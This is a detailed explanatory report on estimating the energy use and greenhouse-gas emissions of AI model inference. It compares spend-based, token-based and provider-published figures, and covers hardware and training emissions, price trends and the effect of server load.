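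A grid average can't include these emissions, because the electricity never enters the grid. If a data centre runs on its own turbines, the regional factor is an average of power stations that don't supply it. Using the US average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour instead of 640 gives just over half the true figure. Company accounts may not help either. An operator reports emissions from turbines it owns in Scope 1, but if it buys the power from a neighbouring plant under contract, the emissions may belong in Scope 2. There is no agreed method for passing the resulting intensity on to customers.

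The gap between 341 and 640 grams overstates what on-site generation adds to the atmosphere, though. If the data centre had connected to the grid instead, an ordinary gas plant might have generated more power to supply it. If that plant emitted 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the on-site turbines would have added 240 grams, not 299. Location-based accounts and estimates of added emissions can therefore differ even when they use the same figure for the turbines' emissions.

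### Spreading the emissions of making the hardware

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* works out the embodied emissions of a token from Nvidia's figure of 164 kilograms for one H100-class card, assuming that the card lasts four years and processes 2.4 billion tokens a year:

164 kilograms ÷ (4 years × 2.4 billion tokens) = 17 grams per million tokens

Host computers, racks, networking and buildings add 25% to 40%, which would bring the total to between 21 and 24 grams. The result depends heavily on how many tokens the card processes over its lifetime. If it processes half as many tokens a year, the embodied emissions of each token double. If it lasts six years instead of four, they fall by a third. Neither change affects how much electricity a request uses.

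A request's embodied emissions depend on how long it uses the hardware, while its electricity emissions depend on that time multiplied by power, so one can rise while the other falls. The power cap that Apartsin and Aperstein tested cut a chip's energy use by about 30% but made each request take about 1.2 times as long, which would raise embodied emissions per request by about a fifth. Both fall when a provider reduces the machine time per request without increasing power. Elsworth and colleagues report that in the year to May 2025, the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33, and its Scope 1 and 3 emissions, which are mostly embodied, fell by a factor of 36.

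Hardware's share of a prompt's emissions also depends on the method of counting electricity. Google's 0.010 grams of hardware emissions are about 30% of the prompt's total with market-based accounting, 11% with location-based accounting and 6% if the electricity comes from on-site gas. Clean-power contracts reduce market-based electricity emissions but not hardware emissions, so the better a provider's contracts, the larger the share of its remaining emissions that comes from manufacturing hardware.

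Hardware plays a much larger role in Alphabet's company accounts than in the prompt figure. For 2025 the accounts list 9.0 million tonnes for capital goods, a category that includes servers and buildings (and, in the published total, a small amount from the use of products Alphabet sells). This is more than three times Alphabet's market-based Scope 2 emissions and about 60% of its location-based ones. One reason for the difference is that the Protocol counts emissions from capital goods in full in the year a company buys them, and Alphabet is buying a great many. The 0.010 grams in the prompt figure includes only a share of the emissions from making machines already in use.

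### Mistral's life-cycle assessment

The French company Mistral AI counted more sources of emissions than Google did. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life-cycle assessment of the model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME. A 400-token reply from Mistral AI's assistant accounts for 1.14 grams of CO2-equivalent. This figure uses location-based emissions for electricity and includes the manufacture of servers.

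Mistral's figure per reply is about 35 times Google's 0.033 grams per prompt. Location-based accounting raises Google's figure to 0.093 grams, so the accounting method explains a factor of nearly three and leaves a factor of 12. Larger models, longer answers, less busy machines and grids with higher emissions per kilowatt-hour could all help explain the rest. Mistral does not publish the electricity used per reply or the carbon intensity it applied, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

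Mistral calls the study a first approximation. The company had to estimate the embodied emissions of its chips because there was no reliable inventory of what goes into making them. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), Carbone 4 identifies electricity as the main source of emissions and hardware as a significant one, and asks Nvidia and its suppliers for better data.

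### Dividing up the training run

Neither Google's figure nor Mistral's 1.14 grams includes training. Including it would mean dividing training emissions, like hardware emissions, over lifetime use. For training, that is the number of tokens the model will process before its provider retires it, which almost no provider publishes.

Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of location-based emissions for training Llama 3.3 70B. Spread over 100 trillion tokens, that adds 0.046 grams to a 400-token reply, which is more than Google's entire published figure for a prompt. Over 10 trillion tokens it adds 0.46 grams, and over a quadrillion it adds 0.005. Meta's market-based figure for the same training run is zero, so by that method training adds nothing to a reply. If a provider replaces a model early, the model's training emissions are spread over fewer tokens, which raises the emissions per token.

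What counts as training is just as unsettled. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that the final run uses a minority of a company's development computing. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and unreleased models. Some models are also trained on the output of a larger one. The proposal would count the emissions from producing that output toward the smaller model, but not the emissions from training the larger one. It would also list training emissions separately, so that the least certain term does not obscure the others.

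Mistral reports a total of 20,400 tonnes for Large 2. It describes this as the footprint of training but adds that it applies "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* treats the total as covering both training and operation. It is also unclear which 18 months Mistral means, because it released the model in July 2024, six months before the January 2025 cut-off.

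If the total includes both, the full emissions per reply can be calculated from one more number, the share of the total that comes from answering requests. Dividing 1.14 grams by that share gives 2.3 grams per reply if the share is one half and 11.4 grams if it is one tenth. Mistral lists the share among the three indicators it considers most important, but suggests that companies be free to keep it internal.

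### What reaches the price

Few of these differences affect what a customer pays. Switching between location-based and market-based accounting changes the reported emissions but not the electricity bill, although the provider does pay for the certificates. A dirtier grid doesn't make electricity more expensive unless someone charges for the emissions. Even then, the effect on the cost of tokens is slight. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add 6.4 cents to a kilowatt-hour from on-site gas. Wickham's server needs about 0.10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, so this would add 0.6 cents per million tokens, or about 1% of the 69 cents he paid.

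Developers accept inefficient turbines for the same reason. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, which is more than a dollar for every kilowatt-hour it uses. Paying an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for inefficient generation would use about 4% of that revenue, while waiting a year for a grid connection would mean losing the whole year's revenue.

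Embodied emissions come closest to following the price. A provider buys its chips in advance and spreads both their cost and their manufacturing emissions over the tokens they produce. If the load on Wickham's server fell to a quarter of capacity, the embodied emissions per token would quadruple along with the serving cost, while the electricity per token would less than double. This link holds only for a given machine at a given price. Nebius raised its rent for an H100 by 17% in October 2026, but that did not change the emissions from making the chip, which had occurred years earlier.

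## Can emissions be read off the bill?

Many companies that buy AI services know little more than what they paid. Corporate carbon accounting allows them to estimate the services' emissions from the invoice alone, as if emissions were proportional to spending.

### Accounting for a purchased service

A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't own the chips or buy their electricity, so the emissions fall under its Scope 3, in the category for purchased goods and services. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the company should count all emissions up to the point where it receives the service, including a share of those from making the servers and buildings. The same tonne of emissions can therefore appear, by design, in both the provider's Scope 2 and the customer's Scope 3.

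The Protocol's guidance describes four ways to calculate the figure. The customer can use the supplier's own carbon figure, or combine partial supplier data, such as electricity use, with general averages. It can also multiply a physical quantity, such as tokens, by average emissions per unit. The spend-based method requires only the amount spent, which the customer multiplies by average emissions per unit of currency.

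How a customer buys AI determines which of these it can use. No major provider yet gives customers an independently checked carbon figure for their own use of a model, according to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (Llopis, 2026). Customers who call a model through its programming interface get token counts for each model. Companies that pay per employee for a chat assistant may see only messages or credits, and companies whose project-management software includes AI see only the subscription fee.

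### Building a spend-based factor

National statisticians compile tables of what each industry buys from every other industry. Analysts add each industry's emissions to the tables and trace the purchases back through the supply chain, from the data centre to the power station and the chip factory. They then divide the total emissions by the sector's sales to get emissions per dollar. Suppose a country's hosting companies sell $100 billion of services a year and the whole chain behind those sales emits 13.4 million tonnes. The method assigns 0.134 kilograms to every dollar spent, whatever the customer bought.

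The sales figure is invented, but the emissions factor of 0.134 per 2023 dollar is real. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* takes it from the free database Open CEDA. The factor covers the whole American data processing and hosting sector, which includes web hosting and managed databases as well as AI. The tables behind such factors are often two to five years old.

Llopis uses a factor of 0.1181 kilograms per euro for computer services in Austria in 2019, from the EXIOBASE database, because no verified American factor was available. The German factor in the same database is 13% higher. A euro bought less in 2025 than in 2019, so Llopis lowers the factor by 19% for inflation, to 0.096 kilograms per 2025 euro. That adjustment uses a general consumer price index, which token prices don't follow.

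When a company estimates emissions by multiplying its spending by a fixed factor, its reported emissions change with the invoice even if the servers do the same work. A customer who negotiates a 30% discount reports 30% lower emissions for the same tokens.

### One invoice, four estimates

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* applies several methods to an invented financial company, FinCo, which spends $100,000 a year on a leading commercial model for staff tools and a customer chatbot. That buys 13.2 billion input tokens and 4.4 billion output tokens.

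| Method | What it starts from | Tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Spend-based factor | The invoice total | 13.4 |
| Tokens, simplified | Total tokens, US average grid | 9.1 |
| Tokens, detailed | Input and output tokens, grid of the eastern US | 5.4 location-based, 3.7 market-based |
| Provider data | Google's published figure per prompt | 4.5 location-based, 3.2 market-based |

The spend-based figure is 2.5 to 4 times the detailed ones. FinCo pays a high price, about $5.70 per million tokens, so each dollar it spends buys less electricity than the average dollar spent on hosting.

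The spend-based factor matches the detailed location-based estimate of 0.31 kilograms per million tokens at a price of about $2.30 per million. Below that price, the error changes direction and the factor gives too low a figure. Wickham paid 69 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3, so the factor would assign those tokens only 0.09 kilograms per million. The detailed method would overstate his emissions, though, because its default rates treat cached tokens as fresh, and most of his were cached.

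The detailed and provider-based estimates agree partly because they share inputs. Google's 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, spread over an assumed 500 tokens, is 0.48 watt-hours per thousand tokens. The detailed method uses separate rates for input and output, but for FinCo's mix of input and output tokens they average exactly the same figure. If Google's median prompt were 1,000 tokens long, the electricity in both estimates would halve.

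Both also include the same 1.8 tonnes for training, which makes up 32% to 56% of the totals. The 1.8 tonnes is based on the assumptions that training emitted 10,000 tonnes and that the model will process 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime. Training would make up 83% of the detailed location-based estimate if the model processed 10 trillion tokens, and 5% if it processed a quadrillion.

### Building the estimate from tokens

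Llopis, of SOMA AI in Barcelona, counts emissions from four sources: the electricity to run the model, the manufacture and transport of the servers, the construction of the data centre, and the final training runs. To estimate the electricity emissions, Llopis takes the measured energy use of H100 chips running open-weight models, multiplies it by 1.5 for the rest of the server, 1.1 for idle machines and 1.2 for PUE, and then multiplies the result by the carbon intensity of the grid.

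The method converts all tokens into output-token equivalents, counting a fresh input token as 0.30 of an output token and a cached one as 0.05. It then divides the total by 1.339 because the measured energy per output token already includes some of the energy used to process prompts. The table gives the resulting emissions in grams for a grid with the world's average carbon intensity.

| Term | Small model | Mid-sized model | Frontier model |
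|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, per million weighted tokens | 34.8 | 113.9 | 424.1 |
| Server manufacture and transport, per million weighted tokens | 0.9 | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| Data-centre construction, per million weighted tokens | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Final training runs, per million billed tokens | 0.6 | 2.9 | 12.8 |

Excluding training, a frontier model emits 12 times as much per token as a small one on the same grid. Among the regions Llopis lists, a mid-sized model emits nine times as much in Singapore as in Sweden. A customer can't work out the model's size or region from the amount on the invoice, and if they know neither, emissions per token could vary about a hundredfold.

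Providers don't disclose the size of closed models, so Llopis assigns each model to a size class by its pricing tier. Models with names such as "mini" or "haiku" are classed as small, "sonnet" or "pro" as mid-sized, and "opus" or "ultra" as frontier. Price therefore affects even an estimate based on tokens, and placing a model one class too high or too low changes the electricity term by a factor of 3.3 to 3.7.

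#### A consultancy and a team of developers

Llopis applies the method to two invented organisations. The first is a European professional-services firm with 200 employees. It spends $525 a year on calls to GPT-4o, which account for 5.4 kilograms of emissions. Its 50 ChatGPT Enterprise users send 18,000 messages, which account for another 3.1 kilograms. The total of 8.5 kilograms is about what a car emits by burning four litres of petrol.

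The firm doesn't know where the models run. The total would be 1.5 kilograms on the Swedish grid and 8.8 kilograms in Singapore. If every model belonged one class higher, the total would be 26.1 kilograms. The firm also pays €8,000 for the office software Notion, which includes AI features at no separate price. The spend-based method gives 769 kilograms for that subscription, 90 times the total for the two services with known use. Llopis declines to call any of it AI emissions because nobody outside Notion can tell what share of the fee pays for AI.

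The second organisation has fifty software developers who use coding agents. No such company has published its token records, so Llopis estimates token use from Anthropic's statement that its coding agent costs companies $150 to $250 per developer per month. At the prices of a mid-tier model, the midpoint of $200 buys about 361 million tokens, most of them cached. If the model is mid-sized, the team's emissions are 2.1 tonnes a year.

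At a frontier model's emissions per token, the same number of tokens would produce 8.3 tonnes. But frontier models cost more, so the same money buys only about 60% as many tokens, which lowers the estimate to 5.0 tonnes. The weights for input tokens also matter much more here than for the consultancy. Llopis found no measurement of the energy used to read a cached token, and the mid-sized model's estimate ranges from 1.4 to 3.0 tonnes as the weights for fresh and cached input vary across their plausible ranges.

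#### How far the spend-based figure is off

The first version of Llopis's paper, from June 2026, estimated that the spend-based method overstates emissions by a factor of 10 to 40. The revised version, which adjusts for inflation, gives a factor of 1.7 to 12.3 for a short chat. The low figure is for GPT-4o mini on the world-average grid, and the high figure is for GPT-4o in the eastern United States.

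Most of the difference between the two ends comes from price. GPT-4o's list price is about 17 times GPT-4o mini's, but on the same grid Llopis's emissions estimate for GPT-4o is only 3.4 times the estimate for GPT-4o mini. A company that moved its chats from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini would report about a 17-fold cut in emissions by the spend-based method, but a 3.4-fold cut by the token-based method.

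Llopis warns that these ratios don't measure the error of either method, because the spend-based factor also covers the provider's offices, staff and everything else in the sector. The token-based estimate is probably also too low, because it uses the most efficient set-up in the benchmark that delivers at least 20 tokens per second to each user. Published figures for mid-sized models are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high. Averaging all the set-ups that meet that speed would double the small-model figure, and the spend-based figure for GPT-4o mini would then be too low instead of too high.

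Token-based methods also give different estimates. For a typical mix of tokens and a mid-sized model, the default rates in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* give emissions of 0.338 kilograms per million tokens, 8.7 times Llopis's 0.039. Electricity accounts for 62% of the gap and training for 32%. The default rates count cooling twice, because they derive energy from Google's figure for its whole service, which already includes cooling, and then multiply by PUE.

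The two estimates of training emissions per token differ by a factor of 34. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* divides 10,000 tonnes by 100 trillion tokens, while Llopis divides 2,040 tonnes, which Meta reported for a 70-billion-parameter model, by 695 trillion. Llopis's token count comes from a single statement by OpenAI that a new coding model had served 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks.

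Llopis's mid-sized factors for the eastern United States put FinCo's emissions at about half a tonne, a tenth of the 5.4 tonnes in the original example. FinCo's result therefore depends more on which token-based method it uses than on whether it counts tokens or dollars. A company that changes method may report a large rise or fall in emissions even if its AI use stays the same.

### Does the cheaper model use less energy?

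A customer choosing between two models may only need to know which one emits less. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, published estimates in September 2026 that allow a rough test of whether customers can tell this from price. Its method is called CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range).

The group first measured more than 20 open-weight models with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs that varied the hardware, the batch size and how it split each model across chips. CLEER then estimates each closed model's energy use from that of the five measured models nearest to it. The group calibrates the results against the few figures that providers have published. It treats Gemini models separately, because outsiders can't measure the energy use of Google's own chips. For these, it starts from Google's published chip energy and scales it by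 the models' observed performance.

Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published how its models compare in energy use, so nobody can check the estimates directly. Boris Gamazaychikov, the group's chief executive, told Heatmap he hopes providers who disagree will "prove it with some actual data".

In about one in five comparisons between two models, the cheaper one had the higher estimated energy use, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time. Price therefore ranks models about as well as token counts did in Yang and Armour's tests of open-weight models, which misordered 18% to 24% of pairs. The true error rate for price could be lower than one in five, because random errors in CLEER's estimates would inflate it, or higher, because matching closed models to open ones by features that also affect their price would reduce the measured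 rate.

A price ranking that is right four times in five is useful to a buyer who has no other information and is choosing among very different models. For the same task, estimated energy use varied by a factor of more than 30 across models, and the providers' top tiers used nearly four times as much as their lightweight ones. Ranking such pairs by price is likely to give the correct order, but errors are probably more frequent than one in five when two models have similar prices.

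The ranking also doesn't give the size of a saving, which a company with an emissions target needs to know. Suppose a company moves ten equal workloads to cheaper models, and eight of the moves halve the energy used while two double it. Total energy use falls by only a fifth, from 10 units to 8, because the two increases cancel half of what the other moves saved.

The type of work can affect energy use as much as the choice of model. With the same model, a typical session of agentic work used 27 times the energy of a typical chat session, and a heavy one more than 100 times. A customer who switched to a model that uses a quarter of the energy, but also moved from chat to agentic work, would still use almost seven times as much energy per session.

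### From one model's price to another's emissions

Wickham went beyond ranking and converted his entire AI bill into emissions. At the US average carbon intensity, his figures for Kimi K3 come to about 0.05 kilograms of emissions per million tokens, or 0.07 per dollar. He applied the per-dollar figure to every model he used, which put his $5,871 of spending over six months at about 410 kilograms.

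He justifies this by assuming that electricity is the main marginal cost of a token, which he finds reasonable, and that providers price their models rationally, which he finds "probably not very reasonable". The stronger argument for his method is that chip time drives both cost and energy use. But this links energy use to the provider's cost, and the customer also pays a markup.

The last column estimates the energy each model used by multiplying the price Wickham recorded paying by his assumed 0.20 kilowatt-hours per dollar.

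| Model | Tokens (millions) | Cost | Price per million tokens | Implied kWh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,448 | $2,510 | $1.73 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,579 | $1,221 | $0.77 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 934 | $645 | $0.69 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 371 | $245 | $0.66 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 408 | $190 | $0.47 | 0.09 |

Only the Kimi K3 figure comes from a calculation about hardware. Fable 5 seems to need two and a half times as much energy as Kimi K3, but a higher markup on a closed model would produce the same number. Estimating emissions from price also fails when different hosts run the same model. AkashML charged three times as much as Wafer for the same agent work on Kimi K3, so the method would assign three times the emissions to AkashML's customers.

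The energy used per dollar also depends on the kind of work. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2 and with Llopis's energy weights, a dollar of typical agent requests uses about 2.4 times as much energy as a dollar of short chats, because cached tokens are steeply discounted. This ignores any charge for writing to the cache. Across Llopis's range of weights for a cached token, the ratio runs from 1.5 to 3.8. Wickham took his per-dollar figure from agent work, so it would be too high for chat even if everything else about it were right.

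His total is less sensitive to these problems than the table suggests. If every model used the same energy per token as Kimi K3, his 6 billion tokens would come to about 300 kilograms instead of 410. His estimate averages 0.20 kilowatt-hours per million tokens across all models. That is three to four times the estimates by Couch and Hausfather for similar work, and somewhat below the estimate by Vartziotis and colleagues.

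Wickham wanted to compare the emissions from his AI use with those from the rest of his life, and a rough figure is enough for that. His coding agents' emissions, scaled up to a year, come to about 780 kilograms. He estimates that his flights over the last 12 months emitted 25,400 kilograms. Even if the true AI figure were four times higher, it would be about an eighth of the figure for flights.

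### Emissions per dollar, side by side

Dividing each estimate by the spending behind it makes the estimates comparable. CLEER is excluded because the group publishes its estimates per session.

| Estimate | What it covers | kWh per dollar | Kilograms per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, spend-based | Whole supply chain of US hosting | – | 0.134 |
| The same, FinCo's tokens, simplified | Electricity, hardware, training | 0.20 | 0.091 |
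| Llopis, spend-based | Whole supply chain of Austrian computer services | – | 0.085 |
| Wickham, Kimi K3 | Electricity | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Wickham, with the server's power draw corrected | Electricity | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, FinCo's tokens, detailed | Electricity, hardware, training | 0.12 | 0.054 (market-based 0.037) |
| The same, Google's figure per prompt | Electricity, hardware, training | 0.08 | 0.045 (market-based 0.032) |
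| Llopis, fifty developers, frontier model at frontier prices | Electricity, hardware, buildings, training | 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Llopis, fifty developers, mid-sized model | Electricity, hardware, buildings, training | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Llopis, consultancy's GPT-4o calls | Electricity, hardware, buildings, training | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, so a company with a $100,000 AI bill could report emissions of anywhere from 1 to 13 tonnes. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the estimates cover, but a good deal comes from price. Wickham's Kimi K3 tokens and the consultancy's GPT-4o tokens produce almost the same emissions, 0.05 and 0.045 kilograms per million. The consultancy paid $4.38 per million tokens and Wickham paid 69 cents, so his emissions per dollar are seven times as high.

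Model size explains the gap between Wickham and the fifty developers. They all did agent work at similar prices per token, but Llopis's mid-sized class averages models with far fewer parameters than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Llopis estimates 0.014 kilowatt-hours per million tokens for the developers' mid-sized model and 0.05 for a frontier model. Wickham's corrected figures give 0.10 for Kimi K3.

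A single conversion factor for all AI spending would therefore be wrong by a different amount for each customer. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests that analysts could build an AI-specific factor from current prices and energy estimates. This would remove web hosting from the average, but the factor would still be the same for every model and region and would go out of date whenever providers changed their prices.

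### What a carbon price would add

Prices would reflect emissions more closely if providers had to pay for their emissions. A charge of $100 a tonne, or 10 cents a kilogram, on the CO2 from average American grid power would raise the price Wickham paid by 0.7%, or by 0.5% after correcting the server's power draw.

The disagreement between the estimates hardly affects this conclusion. The surcharge as a share of the bill is the emissions per dollar multiplied by 10 cents, so the table's figures give increases of between 0.1% and 1.3%. Wickham's price would rise by a tenth only at a carbon price of about $1,400 a tonne using his own figures, or nearly $2,000 using the corrected ones.

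A customer comparing prices would not notice a carbon charge. If one host of Kimi K3 ran entirely on clean power and another on the average American grid, the charge at a $100 carbon price would differ between them by at most half a cent per million tokens. The hosts' prices for the same agent work already differ threefold.

The charge would be easier to see in the provider's accounts. On the average American grid, it would add about 3.5 cents to the 10 cents a provider might otherwise pay for each kilowatt-hour, an increase of about a third. That could influence where the provider builds data centres or how much it spends on efficient cooling.

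## As prices fall and use grows, do energy and emissions follow?

Any conversion factor between dollars, tokens and emissions goes out of date, because prices and the energy needed for a typical request have both fallen fast since 2023, but at different rates. An analyst who applies an old factor to later use also has to know whether existing or new servers handle the added requests, because sending more traffic to underused servers adds far less electricity use than running new ones.

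### How fast prices have fallen

Models keep improving, so this year's average price and last year's are prices for different products. Analysts usually deal with this by fixing a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using models released between late 2021 and early 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

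In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for each output token, and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million, about 310 times less. The fastest price declines were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

Price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. A model that costs half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

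They then split the fall in prices among competition, cheaper chips and better algorithms. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so they assumed that its price stays close to the cost of the chips. Where prices across all models fell faster than open-weight prices, they attributed the difference to competition. Next they factored out the fall in chip prices, which they put at 30% a year for the same performance, and attributed the rest to better algorithms, a broad category that includes smaller models trained to match larger ones. The factors in each column multiply to the total, apart from rounding.

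| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

Only the algorithms and, to some extent, the chips save energy as well as money.

The split assumes that open-weight hosts charge close to cost. By Wickham's figures, though, hosts of Kimi K3 charge 2.4 to 7 times the serving cost, so markups on open-weight models can shrink too, and some of the gain credited to algorithms may come from competition. The estimates are also uncertain. For software engineering, the estimated price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year, but there are so few data that the price may not have fallen at all. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model instead of only the best value, the price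 of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. In an earlier analysis, they found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so a customer whose models write long answers would have saved less than the blended price suggests.

Gundlach and colleagues found that, even as prices fell, running whichever model held the record score became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but computation increases a hundredfold, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

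Du tracked the price per token without holding the score constant. Among models under 50 cents per million input tokens, the price halved every 1.10 years, and among those from 50 cents to $5 it halved every 1.55 years. Above $5, prices did not decline steadily, and companies kept releasing new models at high prices. In February 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 at $75 per million input tokens, within weeks of launching the small reasoning model o3-mini at $1.10. Du's tiers somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the top tier excludes any model whose price has fallen below $5.

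The evidence on whether prices kept falling into 2026 is mixed. Du estimates that the quality customers could buy for a dollar quadrupled during 2024 but rose by only 3.5% over the following year. Gundlach and colleagues found rapid declines through November 2025, though they measured quality with benchmark scores, while Du used a rougher index. Du's prices end in March 2026. In the autumn, chip rents rose while some hosts of Kimi K3 halved their prices. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $16 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4 at launch, assuming the same mix of input and output. The price of a leading model has fallen by about a fifth a year since March 2023, while the price of matching GPT-4's original scores has fallen by a factor of hundreds.

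### How fast energy per prompt has fallen

Google is the only large provider to have published a trend in energy use. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy for its median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to higher machine utilization, with the remaining difference due to rounding. Google's clean-power contracts also lowered the carbon intensity it uses to calculate emissions, so total emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44. With location-based intensities, emissions from electricity would have fallen by a factor of about 35.

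Google's median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours after a 33-fold fall, which implies that it used about 8 watt-hours a year earlier. That is more than twenty times other estimates for ordinary chat, which suggests that Google started with an inefficient service and that energy use will not fall this much every year.

Google's median is the average energy per prompt of whichever model served the middle prompt, so a small change in the share of prompts each model serves can also change the result a lot. Suppose a service has a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 5. If the small model's share of prompts rises from 45% to 55%, the reported median falls from 5 watt-hours to 0.2, a factor of 25, while the average over all prompts falls only 17%, from 2.84 to 2.36. Google developed smaller models for serving during this period, so a shift like this may explain some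 of the 33-fold fall, but the published figures don't show how much.

The price studies also hold quality constant by tracking the price of reaching a fixed score, and they assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model that reaches it. Google's figure tracks what people actually use, and the answers may improve or change in length from one year to the next, so neither trend can substitute for the other, even if both were exact.

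By a rough estimate, the energy needed to reach a given score may fall by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, while price falls by a factor of 5 to 10. The performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 30% to 40% a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026). If better algorithms cut energy as much as they cut cost, by a factor of about 3.2 a year, the two together would cut energy for a given score by a factor of 4.2 to 4.5 a year. Gundlach and colleagues also cite measurements in which energy efficiency on the same hardware improved by a factor of 3.1 between 2023 and 2025, or about 1.8 a year. Including the gain from newer chips raises this to about 2.4 a year.

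| Measure | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | Late 2021 to early 2025 | Falls 9 to 900 times |
| Price of a benchmark run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Falls 5 to 10 times |
| Price of a benchmark run with the best model (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rises 3 to 18 times |
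| Price per token, models under 50 cents (Du) | December 2022 to March 2026 | Falls 1.9 times |
| Energy per median Gemini prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | May 2024 to May 2025 | Falls 33 times |
| Performance per watt of leading chips (IEA) | 2016 to 2025 | Rises 1.3 to 1.4 times |

### Adding traffic to servers that are already running

The total energy of a service is the product of four quantities:

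Energy = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × energy per token

A forecaster who multiplies today's energy use by expected growth in users assumes the other three factors stay the same. Energy per token, in particular, can change because it depends on how full the servers are.

A hypothetical server draws 10 kilowatts at full load, when it answers 10,000 requests an hour, and 3 kilowatts when idle. The 30% idle share is Wickham's assumption, and power is assumed to rise linearly with load. Traffic then triples, from 25% of capacity to 75%. Making the server's eight chips accounts for 104 grams of embodied emissions an hour, based on the rough figure of 13 grams per chip-hour in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*.

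| | 25% load | 75% load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 2,500 | 7,500 | 3 times |
| FLOPs, and the customers' bill at list price | | | 3 times |
| Power (kilowatts) | 4.75 | 8.25 | 1.7 times |
| Energy per request (watt-hours) | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.58 times |
| Embodied emissions per hour (grams) | 104 | 104 | None |
| Embodied emissions per request (grams) | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.33 times |

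If emissions rose in proportion to FLOPs or spending, they would triple. At Google's location-based intensity of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, they rise from 1,743 to 2,950 grams an hour, a factor of 1.7. At its market-based intensity of 94 grams, they rise by a factor of only 1.6, because the hardware's unchanged emissions make up more of the total.

How much electricity use rises with traffic depends on how much power servers draw when idle. If an idle server drew 10% of its full power, tripling the traffic would multiply electricity use by 2.4. If it drew 60%, electricity use would be multiplied by only 1.3. Operators can also make electricity use follow demand more closely. Google, for example, moves models between machines as demand changes, so that fewer machines sit idle.

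The example also shows the difference between average and marginal energy. At 25% load, the average request uses 1.9 watt-hours. The 5,000 extra requests add 3.5 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 watt-hours each, because the server would have drawn its idle power anyway. This marginal figure is the right one for estimating what one more question adds to today's electricity use. Planning for years of growth requires a higher figure, because a provider whose servers fill up buys more of them, and each new server adds its own idle power and embodied emissions. If the provider aims for 75% load, each request then adds about 1.1 watt-hours, the average at that load.

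Low marginal energy also limits how much electricity customers save by using AI less. If traffic on this server halved from 75% of capacity to 37.5%, its electricity use would fall by only 32%, unless the operator switched some machines off.

A provider can gain from filling its servers only once. Raising this server's load from 25% to 100% would cut its energy per request by a factor of 1.9, and any further growth in use would need more machines. Google's gain from fuller machines, a factor of 1.4, is about what this server would gain by going from 25% load to 46%.

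### More servers, longer answers and agents

Suppose the server is already at 75% of capacity when traffic triples. The provider then needs three servers, and electricity and embodied emissions triple along with FLOPs and the bill, so a fixed factor works well. If the two new servers use 35% less energy per request, the median saving Chung and colleagues measured for the B200 over the H100, electricity use rises to 2.3 times its original level rather than tripling.

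Electricity can also grow faster than traffic. A provider that expects more growth might install five extra servers instead of two. The six servers would run at 37.5% load and together draw 4.1 times as much power as the single server did, and embodied emissions would be six times as high. Emissions per request would be higher than before until customers arrive to fill the new machines.

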